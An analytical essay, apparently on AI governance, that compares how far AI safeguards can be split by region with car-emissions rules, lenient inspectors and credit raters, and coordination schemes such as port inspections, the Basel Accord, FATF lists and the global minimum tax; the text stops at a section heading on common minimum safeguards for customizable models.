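In 2025 Congress took away California's authority to ban sales of new petrol cars from 2035. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state's rules (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The EPA had sent California's waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a recent federal regulation by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. California sued, arguing that a waiver isn't a regulation, and the case was still pending in November 2026.

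The EPA tried the same method again in June 2026 with four more waivers for cars, trucks and garden equipment, one of them from 2009. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell blocked the attempt with a preliminary injunction. She wrote that the EPA could not reclassify the waivers for Congress and ignore the consequences. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, called the move an unlawful way around administrative procedure.

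The administration appealed within two weeks, Shepardson (2026) reports in *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*. By then Howell had also ruled against the EPA over California's rules for ships and harbour craft. Senior Republican senators backed the appeal on November 4, but Shepardson (2026) reports in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that the Senate had not voted on the four waivers and had effectively run out of time. Repeal under this law would be hard to undo, because an agency can't later issue substantially the same rule without new legislation.

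Vogel's carmakers had reason to prefer one strict standard to two different ones. By 2025, many carmakers saw a chance to remove the strict standard instead. Non-divisibility may have made repeal more attractive, because a company that builds one version for every market pays for the strict rule on every car. Suppose a rule adds $100 to the cost of each car, and a company sells 200,000 cars in California and a million elsewhere. Repeal would save it $20 million if it builds a separate version for California, but up to $120 million if it builds one version for everyone.

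Some companies gain from strict rules and will defend them. California has required carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles or buy credits from companies that exceed their quota. The clean-transport research organisation ICCT (2017) notes that Tesla profited substantially from selling these credits. But a sales quota is easier to confine to one state than an exhaust limit, since a carmaker can send its electric cars to California and its petrol cars to Texas.

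American state laws on AI face a similar danger. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. If states lose the power to regulate AI vendors, they can no longer make those vendors raise their standards.

### Why AI safeguards are easy to divide

Siegmann and Anderljung treat the divisibility question as a comparison of profits. A company that has already built a compliant product for Europe will sell it elsewhere if doing so earns more than selling a separate version there. The compliant product may cost more to supply and lose some customers, but selling it everywhere avoids the expense of developing, testing and maintaining two products.

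A hypothetical carmaker sells a million cars a year outside the market with strict emissions rules. If cleaner parts add $100 to each car and buyers outside that market won't pay extra, using the parts everywhere costs the company $100 million a year. If a separate engine would cost $150 million a year, the company builds one clean model for everybody. A hypothetical AI vendor would lose $20 million a year in sales if it used its strict filter outside Europe, because the filter blocks questions from customers such as hospitals. A second filter setting might cost $100,000 a year to maintain, so the vendor keeps both settings and uses the strict one only in Europe.

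The amounts are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic. A vendor can use adjustable settings, like those Microsoft and Amazon already offer, to treat a hospital in Ohio differently from one in Lyon without building a new model.

Siegmann and Anderljung call the point at which two versions separate a "fork". An early fork, such as different training data, duplicates much of the work, while a late one may change only the user interface. By that reasoning, the pull of a strict market should vary between safeguards:

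| Safeguard | What a looser second version requires | Likely pull on other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Filter strictness | A different setting | Weak |
| Monitoring and data retention | Different contract terms and storage | Weak |
| Trained refusals | More training and another round of tests | Moderate |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | A new training run, or retraining on the missing material | Fairly strong |
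| Tests and documentation of the general model | Little reason to make one | Strong |

A vendor that leaves dangerous knowledge out of a model may not have to leave it out for every customer. Instead of training a leading model twice, the vendor could teach the filtered model the missing subject for customers elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues found this harder than undoing other safeguards, but it still takes much less computation than training a model from scratch. The vendor would have to decide whether those customers justified the extra training.

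Open-weight models are harder to release in different versions for different regions, because everyone downloads the same file. If a developer trains a refusal into the model for Europe, a hospital in Ohio gets it too, but the hospital can remove it with further training.

Vendors that can set different defaults for each region may still have reasons to keep them the same. A bank with offices in Paris and Chicago may want the same settings in both, to avoid running two sets of checks. Some buyers may also treat European compliance as a sign of quality, and a vendor could look careless if journalists discovered that it protected Europeans better than Americans. These pressures depend on customers or reporters noticing the difference.

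Where the harm comes from also matters. California's drivers cause much of the state's smog, so a rule for cars sold there does a lot of good even if no other state copies it. But a fraudster in another country can use a loosened model to cheat people in Lyon, and strict filters for European customers would do nothing to stop this. Europe therefore needs its AI rules to spread abroad more than California needed other states to copy its car rules.

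### How far the EU's AI rules have spread

In 2022, when the EU AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of it would influence both products and laws abroad. They expected the strongest effect on products such as medical devices, and thought some general-purpose models might also change if compliance would otherwise require a separate EU version from early in development. They estimated that Europe made up at least 15% of the world's AI market, enough to keep most large companies selling there.

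The prediction about laws has come partly true. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" systems, a category similar to the EU's "high-risk" one. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with a similar structure in December 2024. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed its start date. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that such similarities are hard to interpret, because governments facing the same problem may write similar laws without copying each other.

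Evidence about products is more mixed. The EU's rules for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code that helps providers comply, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The companies that signed sell largely the same general models worldwide, so any extra testing they do for Europe probably covers customers elsewhere too. However, several of them already tested for severe risks, so it is hard to tell how much the EU's rules added.

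Other companies have varied their products by region or withheld them from some places. Meta's licence for the Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, excludes people and companies based in the EU, though it lets them use products that others build with the models. After the Grok scandal, xAI blocked revealing edits of images of real people for all X users, but blocked the generation of similar images from scratch only in countries where they were illegal.

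The strict rules may also weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, after complaints from industry and delays in writing the technical standards. Companies have less reason to change their products, in Europe or elsewhere, until the rules take effect.

Nobody seems to have measured whether vendors' filters and refusals differ between Europe and other markets. A researcher could open matching business accounts in Frankfurt and Virginia, send the same requests to the same models, and compare the answers and default settings. The comparison should include negotiated terms, because a vendor could keep identical defaults but approve exceptions more readily in Virginia.

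## Inspectors and raters paid by those they judge

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much, and drivers choose the garage and pay for the test. A garage may lose a customer if it fails a car, but wrongly passing the car adds to the pollution other people breathe. AI vendors have more in common with these garages than with states that compete for banks or factories. Both are private firms selling a service whose strictness some customers dislike, and much of the harm from leniency falls on people who are neither customers nor voters. Credit rating agencies and pollution auditors are also often paid by those they judge.

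### Garages with rivals nearby

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests that 11,423 New York stations carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the test price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't attract drivers by charging less. Most of the money came from later repairs, which could bring in far more than the test. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

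The researchers counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They compared pass rates, adjusting for the cars' make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this means stations passed roughly one in 80 of the cars they would otherwise have failed. The first rival probably had about three times this effect.

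The 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars, did not pass more vehicles when other stations were close by. Nearby rivals also made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. These results make it less likely that stations in busy areas pass more vehicles because they see cleaner cars or because their mechanics learn tricks from one another.

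The pattern also matched a known way to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before the test, but this also clears several indicators that are set again only after some driving. New York allowed two unset indicators in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one in newer cars, which made older cars easier to pass dishonestly. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of newer ones.

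Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests if no station had had a nearby rival, which is only about 2% of the failures in their data. The true effect is probably larger, since drivers will travel more than two blocks for an easy test, and a few very dirty cars cause much of the pollution. They acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because the number of rivals in an area isn't random.

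New stations responded to each extra rival about four times as strongly as established ones, which fits the idea that newcomers loosen standards first. However, a new station without rivals passed fewer cars than an established one. By these estimates, it would pass more only if it had at least five nearby rivals, and only about 6% of stations had that many.

New York's fixed prices also limit the comparison with AI. Dewatripont and Tirole argued that a strict seller can keep customers by offering a discount, but these garages couldn't offer one. Sweden provides a better test. In *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, Habte and Holm (2022) studied 22.5 million car inspections there from 2010 to 2015. Regulators had designed the market to discourage leniency, but stations facing more competition were still more lenient.

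*Essays on competition and consumer choice* (Habte 2018) found that Swedish drivers also respond to prices, so inspection stations could compete on price. Competition led stations to stay open longer, and better access to them after the state monopoly ended was worth about 100 kronor to the average customer. Stations evidently still competed on leniency, even though they could compete on price and opening hours.

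### Does reputation keep raters strict?

A credit rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the rating, but the company usually pays for it. Investors used to pay, until cheap photocopying made it easy for them to share ratings.

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened to ratings by Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) as a third agency, Fitch, grew. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare industries as well as years. Between the first and second halves of their 1995–2006 sample, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in most transport businesses.

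The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine after adjusting for companies' finances and lasting differences between them.

Investors could have allowed for this generosity if they had known about it, but the ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the difference in bond yields and predicted default less accurately. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with safer ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

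Companies couldn't hide bad ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all corporate bonds sold publicly in America, whether or not the company pays. Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. An agency stays strict to protect its future profits, so it has less reason to be strict when competition reduces them. Defaults are also rare and may happen years after a rating, so a small loss of rigour is hard to detect.

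Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch’s Market Share on Credit Ratings*, dispute the finding. They found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may, for example, have grown fastest in industries that deserved better ratings for reasons missing from the data. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share alone. Deserved upgrades also wouldn't obviously explain why ratings became worse at predicting default.

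Evidence from government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. The evidence that competition weakens credit ratings is therefore less solid than the evidence that it weakens car inspections.

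Stock analysts, by contrast, did better work when they faced competition, according to research that Becker and Milbourn cite. The investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and mistakes are soon discovered. Who pays, and how quickly errors appear, may therefore matter as much as the number of competitors.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

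Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement, with the regulator's help, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules | Change for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | Researchers assign one at random | A lenient report no longer wins clients |
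| Payment | The factory pays whatever the two agree | A central fund pays 45,000 rupees on average | Fees cover real measurements and don't depend on pleasing the factory |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers remeasure a random 20% of readings | False readings may come to light |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees range from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees | Accurate auditors earn more |

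Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The problem was worse for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found only 7% of factories over the limit when 59% were.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

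About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, but they did not necessarily reach the limit.

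The regulator's penalties help explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. An honest audit therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than it gave the others.

The researchers introduced several changes together, so they couldn't measure each one's effect separately. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who checked the readings might start colluding with auditors. The experiment also didn't vary the number of auditors competing for work, so it is evidence about who chooses and pays the auditor, not about the number of rivals.

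According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers promoted their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in another country or industry.

### When an AI vendor acts as an inspector

AI vendors sometimes have to judge the customers who pay them. For example, Microsoft tests tuned models before deployment, and Amazon considers requests for looser content moderation. A customer who gets a strict decision could switch to a rival, just as a driver whose car fails an inspection goes to another garage.

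The car-inspection studies apply most directly to these decisions. They suggest vendors may give way in borderline cases without changing any written policy. For example, a safety team might choose an easier test for a large customer. In Gujarat, the engineers independently rechecked a random fifth of auditors' readings, but nobody does the same for vendors' approvals.

The comparison is weaker for ordinary sales of a model. A driver wants only a certificate from the garage, but a hospital also needs a model that is good at medicine. If one vendor's model is clearly better, the hospital is like the luxury-car owners for whom nearby rival garages made no difference.

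Vendors may also avoid direct competition by specializing. In an economic model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if those firms respond to new rivals by serving a niche. A vendor known for medical models might keep hospitals as customers because of its expertise, even if it doesn't offer the loosest filter.

But selling a useful product doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Researchers interviewed in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. A car's excess pollution is hard for a buyer to notice, and so are a tuned model's weakened refusals.

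A vendor probably has more to lose from a public failure than a garage does. Drivers have little reason to leave a garage that passed somebody else's dirty car, and some may prefer it. But if a model with loosened safety settings helps someone poison a patient, the vendor may also lose banks and schools that never wanted the looser setting. New York's garages mainly risked punishment by the state, which revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended 109 in 2010.

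Still, concern for reputation may not keep standards high. In 1995 a former Moody's executive called the agency's track record "our bread and butter", yet Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that its ratings got worse as competition grew. An AI vendor's concern for its reputation should protect safeguards best when failures are quick to appear, public and easy to trace.

### Which customers want a pass?

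AI customers resemble drivers who want their cars to pass inspection when they benefit from leniency and most of the harm falls on someone else. The table compares some likely customers.

| Customer | What it gains from leniency | Who bears most of the cost of failure | Like a driver seeking a pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a help desk | Fewer refused questions | The bank and its customers | Only slightly |
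| Hospital with a model for its specialists | Frank answers about overdoses | Patients and the hospital; strangers if someone misuses the model | Partly |
| Lender that needs approval for a tuned model | A quicker launch | Applicants it treats unfairly | Mostly |
| Business selling sexualized images of real people | More content to sell | The people in the images | Very much |
| Criminal posing as a security firm | Help with cyberattacks | The victims | Very much |

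A bank has good reason to want a strict model, because bad advice would bring complaints and possibly lawsuits. A hospital has a similar reason to check medical answers, but much less reason to check whether the model will help with fraud. So even a customer with good reason to check for some failures may neglect others.

The same customer may also want strictness from one supplier and leniency from another. A lender loses money on bad loans, so it wants its model to predict accurately who will repay. But if a regulator requires a test for discrimination, the lender may simply want the model to pass. Seth and colleagues' credit assistant would have failed an honest discrimination test even after repair. If lenders could choose and pay the testers, the testers would face much the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors.

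Few of the businesses that have publicly explained their choice of vendor seem to have wanted a lenient one. A small group of customers could still influence a vendor's defaults if they spend heavily or can easily switch vendors. Vendors could limit that influence by granting exceptions only to customers they have checked, but they would then have to judge customers they are trying to keep.

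## Coordination that stopped or slowed the fall of standards

In Gujarat, a single regulator could change who chose and paid the auditors. Nobody has that power over the world's ship registers, banks or tax havens. Since the 1980s, groups of countries have instead agreed on common standards and used access to their own ports, banks and markets to make others meet them.

### Inspecting ships in port

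Open ship registers let owners escape their own countries' rules, but their ships still have to enter ports such as Rotterdam to deliver cargo. In 1982, four years after the *Amoco Cadiz* spill, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports against international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. The group now has 27 active members, including Canada, and suspended Russia in 2022.

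Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious defects, and ports can ban ships they have detained repeatedly. Neither step needs the consent of Panama or Liberia, because a country has authority over ships that enter its ports. The agreement also reduces the risk that a strict port will lose traffic to a laxer one along the coast, by having neighbouring ports inspect in the same way.

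The members publish white, grey and black lists that rank flags by their detentions over three years. The figures below come from the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), its annual report for 2025.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
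| Togo | 213 | 28 | 13.1% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The white list is not very demanding. Panama's ships were detained at a higher rate than the average of about 4%, and Panama could have had about 30 more detentions and stayed on the list. A place on it is still worth having, because a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list, and low-risk ships are inspected every two or three years instead of every few months.

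Registers therefore watch their fleets' inspection records. According to Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026), Cyprus's register sends shipowners a 51-page analysis of its fleet's inspections and detentions and urges them to deal with the most common defects. Port inspections also helped improve Liberia's fleet. The black list shrank from 14 flags in 2018 (Maritime Professional, *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*) to 10 in 2025.

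Detention rates are less encouraging. They fell from 3.9% of inspections in 2016 to 2.9% in 2020, then rose to 4.3% in 2022 and were still 4.2% in 2025. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so a higher rate could mean they have become better at finding bad ones. But they also found about 3.1 defects per inspection in 2025, compared with 2.2 in 2019, and the Paris MoU treats the high detention rate as a possible sign of declining standards.

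A similar group of Asian and Pacific ports claims more success. World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* repeats the group's argument that inspections work, citing a decline in both accidents and detentions. Newer ships could explain both trends, and the group is judging its own work. A better test would follow individual owners after their flag was put on the black list, to see whether they repaired their ships, changed flags or moved to other routes.

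Some ships seem to trade where conditions are easier. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* reports that Black Sea ports detained 9.07% of the ships they inspected in 2025, though stricter inspectors would also produce a high figure. Other ships sail under false flags, or pass along European coasts without calling at a port. They stay out of inspectors' reach, as does a business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

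### A common minimum for bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put in, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Capital costs a bank more than deposits do. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 12% and depositors accept 5%. A bank that funds a $100 loan with $8 of capital and $92 of deposits pays $5.56 a year for the money. A rival with only $4 of capital pays $5.28, so it can charge less for the loan.

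In 1988, bank regulators from a dozen rich countries agreed in the Basel Accord that international banks must hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and required $8 of capital. A $100 mortgage counted half and required $4, while a rich country's government bonds required none.

The usual explanation is that a bank failure in one country can bring down banks in others, so all the countries gain from stronger banks. But a regulator that raises its requirement alone sends business to foreign rivals, and a common minimum removes the fear of that loss.

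Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that domestic politics explains the Accord better. After several countries failed to repay their debts in the early 1980s, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, but the banks objected that foreign banks would undercut them. A rule that also bound foreign banks solved the politicians' problem by moving part of the cost abroad. The rule fell heavily on Japanese banks, which held little capital and made over a third of international loans in the 1980s.

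According to Oatley and Nabors, the other countries agreed to the Basel Accord only after the United States used its power in financial markets to end the existing arrangement. In 1987 the United States agreed on a joint standard with Britain, which meant foreign banks might have to meet that standard in New York and London. As a hypothetical example, suppose Japanese banks earned 10 under the old arrangement and would earn 6 under the Accord, but only 3 if they lost access to both cities. Japan would sign, even though it would be worse off than before the negotiations.

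The question is whether Japan ended up better off than it would have been under the old rules, and the use of pressure doesn't settle that. A country might need pushing even into an agreement that benefits everyone, if it would rather enjoy stable markets while others pay for them. Japan's banking crisis in the 1990s suggests that its taxpayers and depositors needed better-capitalized banks, whatever the banks' shareholders lost. Oatley and Nabors seem persuasive about why the Accord happened and who paid for it, but their account doesn't show that the common minimum was a bad one.

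Average capital at large banks in the main signatory countries rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though markets and national regulators were also pressing them to hold more. Many countries outside the group adopted the standard too, partly because their banks wanted to operate in the big financial centres.

The Accord's crude categories left a loophole. A loan to a struggling company needed the same $8 of capital as a loan to a thriving one, so a bank could take more risk, and earn more interest, without adding any. Each country also supervised its own banks, so a regulator could be generous about what counted as capital.

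Regulators replaced the Accord with more detailed rules, and tightened them after the 2008 financial crisis. They agreed on the last part of that package in 2017, but adoption has been slow. American regulators proposed in 2023 to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. After heavy lobbying, they outlined a version with an increase of about 9%, but they had adopted neither version by the end of 2025. In January 2025 the Bank of England delayed its own rules until 2027, citing uncertainty about American timing and British competitiveness. The EU applied most of the package that month but postponed the part on trading risks until 2027.

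Most of the post-crisis requirements remain despite these delays, and they are much stricter than the 1988 rules. But the delays follow the pattern of a race to lower standards. The country whose pressure produced the original agreement hesitated, and the others slowed down so that their banks wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

### Naming countries that tolerate money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Evaluators from other countries assess each country's laws and how well it enforces them. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a grey list if it promises to fix them, or on a blacklist if it doesn't cooperate. In February 2021 the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea, and the grey list contained 19 countries and territories, including Panama and the Cayman Islands,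 according to *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021).

FATF asks governments to take measures against blacklisted countries. Grey-listing carries no official penalty, but foreign banks in effect impose one. A bank in Ghana that wants to send dollars abroad usually needs an account with a large foreign bank. Once Ghana is on the grey list, the foreign bank has to check the Ghanaian bank's payments more carefully, and may close the account if the fees no longer cover the work. This applies even though Ghana isn't a member of FATF.

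Kida and Paetzold studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated a reduction of 1.3% to 2.6% of GDP. Both measure flows against GDP in the same quarter, so for an economy with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, the estimated reductions are $760 million and $130–260 million.

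Part of the gap arises because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing from earlier reactions to a bad evaluation. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decisions. Weak institutions might scare investors away even without a list, so the smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the list's own effect. An earlier study of 38 tax havens found little systematic effect, while another found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer international payments.

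The threat of grey-listing can change laws even if governments overestimate the damage. U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023), a review focused on sub-Saharan Africa, concludes that grey-listing has led to successful reforms. La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes businesses and campaigners who used the prospect of economic harm to press their governments to comply.

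Critics reply that many of these reforms exist mainly on paper. A government can pass a law, open an investigation unit and train bank staff without convicting a launderer. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while harming their economies. Lagarda and Verastegui's own results measure the pressure on banks and don't show that money laundering fell. FATF has partly accepted the criticism, since the round of evaluations it began in late 2025 gives more weight to whether a country's system works in practice.

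The penalty is also poorly targeted, since it falls on honest importers as well as launderers. It outlasts the offence, because only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list. The list is therefore better at deterring countries that aren't on it than at rewarding those that reform. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unexplained flows, which may reflect money moving to informal channels, but the rise was too small to account for the drop.

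### A floor under company taxes

*Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2002) reports that rich countries' average tax rate on company profits fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to under 35% by 2001. In 1992 an expert committee recommended a minimum rate of 30% for the European Union. Every European country had a higher rate at the time, except for Ireland's special rate for manufacturers. There was no penalty for ignoring the recommendation, and ten years later a third of EU members had rates of 30% or less.

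Corporate tax rates could have fallen because countries were competing or because governments were all following the same economic fashion. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) tested this with data from 21 countries between 1982 and 1999. It estimated how each country's taxes responded to the others' and found a response only between countries that let capital move freely. This suggests competition, since governments following a fashion would have had no reason to wait until capital could leave. The paper attributes almost all of the fall that its model predicts to the removal of capital controls.

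If other countries cut their corporate tax rates by 10 percentage points, a country cut its own by about 7. A later review of many such studies, *Corporate tax competition* (2021), also found signs of competition but warned that the estimates depend on researchers' statistical choices.

The minimum tax that took effect in 2024 has the penalty that the 1992 proposal lacked. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a tax haven that charges 5%. It pays the haven €5 million and owes another €10 million, ignoring an allowance for wages and physical assets. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* gives the order in which governments may collect this top-up:

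1. The haven itself may collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If the haven doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters may.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates may.

The haven's low rate no longer saves the company anything once enough other countries apply these rules. If the haven doesn't join, a foreign treasury collects the €10 million, so the haven does better to collect it itself. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Bermuda, Jersey and Guernsey now expect substantial revenue from the tax. Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10% of multinationals there were leaving because of it. Ireland expects €5 billion next year, The Irish Times (2026) reports in *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*.

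*MNE responses to the global minimum tax* is the first study of what companies did. It comes from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that hosted the negotiations, and compares groups just above and just below the €750 million threshold. Groups above it paid higher effective tax rates in 2024, but their investment and employment did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The investment result is provisional because one year is a short time in which to move a factory. The OECD estimates the extra revenue at €79–109 billion, or 2.4–3.4% of the world's company tax receipts, according to a news report carried by WDEZ.

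Forecasts of the longer-term effect are larger. The OECD (2026) expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by 23–45%, compared with having no tax. These figures come from a model, and the OECD promoted the tax, so they deserve less confidence than the comparison around the threshold.

The average corporate tax rate stopped falling before governments agreed on the 15% minimum tax in 2021, so the agreement didn't end the long fall. OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), which covers many more countries than Devereux and colleagues did, gives an average rate of 28.0% in 2000, 21.5% in 2019 and 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026. The negotiations may have discouraged further cuts, and the tax may now prevent new ones.

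Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* draws a more sceptical conclusion from the OECD's study. It argues that countries could have taxed their own multinationals without a global system, as the United States had done, because tax bills rose most clearly for companies whose home country applied the second rule above. But a smaller country that tried this alone might see companies move their headquarters, which the third rule guards against. That rule had barely begun to operate in 2024, so the first year's data can't show whether it was needed.

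### The exemption for American companies

Since January 2026, multinationals with American parents have been exempt from the second and third rules. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) traces the exemption to a G7 deal in June 2025 and gives the official reason for it, which is that American law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Congress had also been considering a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, and dropped it after the deal.

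The accounting firm EY (2026) explains that American groups still pay domestic top-up taxes. If the haven in the example collects its own top-up, an American group there pays €15 million, as any other group would. If the haven abolishes the top-up, the group pays €5 million there and otherwise faces only America's own minimum tax. That tax applies to most foreign income combined, so high taxes paid in Germany can offset low ones in the haven.

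A tax haven that hosts mainly American companies therefore has a reason to abolish its top-up tax, or never to introduce one. It would lose revenue from the companies already there but might attract others. Regfollower reports that governments have promised to review such risks to fair competition by 2029.

Governments can also compete without cutting the tax rate, by letting companies deduct more from their taxable profits. *The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition* (EU Tax Observatory, 2025) finds that such changes lowered effective rates in EU countries by 0.6 percentage points, on top of 0.9 points from cuts in the headline rate. It predicts that the minimum tax will speed up this shift as governments redesign their incentives to comply with it. An AI vendor could compete in a similar way by keeping a strict public default and granting generous private exceptions.

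### Which features mattered

The 30% minimum tax rate of 1992 was as easy to measure as the later 15% one, so a clear standard isn't enough. The 15% minimum worked better because other governments could collect the tax when a tax haven didn't. Those governments also have a reason to act, because they keep the money they collect. Similarly, a port that detains a dangerous ship protects its own coast. Enforcement is harder to sustain when it harms the enforcer's own interests, as when a bank regulator makes its own banks hold more capital than their rivals.

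Outsiders comply when they need access to a market more than those who control it need them. Panama needs European ports, and Ghana's banks can't easily operate without dollars. But the United States could threaten the countries that wanted to tax its companies, and it won an exemption. Even the most effective of these penalties may therefore fail against a member or outsider that is powerful enough.

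| Arrangement | Measurable standard | Who checks | Market that outsiders need | Penalty without universal membership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris MoU | Yes, defects on the ship | Inspectors in the port, not the flag country | European and Canadian ports | Detention or a ban | Large open registers improved; the worst ships avoid ports |
| Basel Accord | Yes, but crude | Mainly the bank's home regulator | New York and London | Restricted access for foreign banks | Capital rose; members now delay later rules |
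| FATF lists | Yes for laws, poor for actual laundering | Evaluators from other countries | International payments | Foreign banks cut back | New laws; effect on crime uncertain |
| 15% minimum tax | Yes, though incentives complicate it | Tax authorities, including foreign ones | Countries where multinationals have headquarters or operations | Another country collects the top-up | Companies pay more; American groups partly exempt |
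| EU's proposed 30% minimum | Yes | Nobody | None used | None | Rates fell through it |

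## Common minimum safeguards for customizable models

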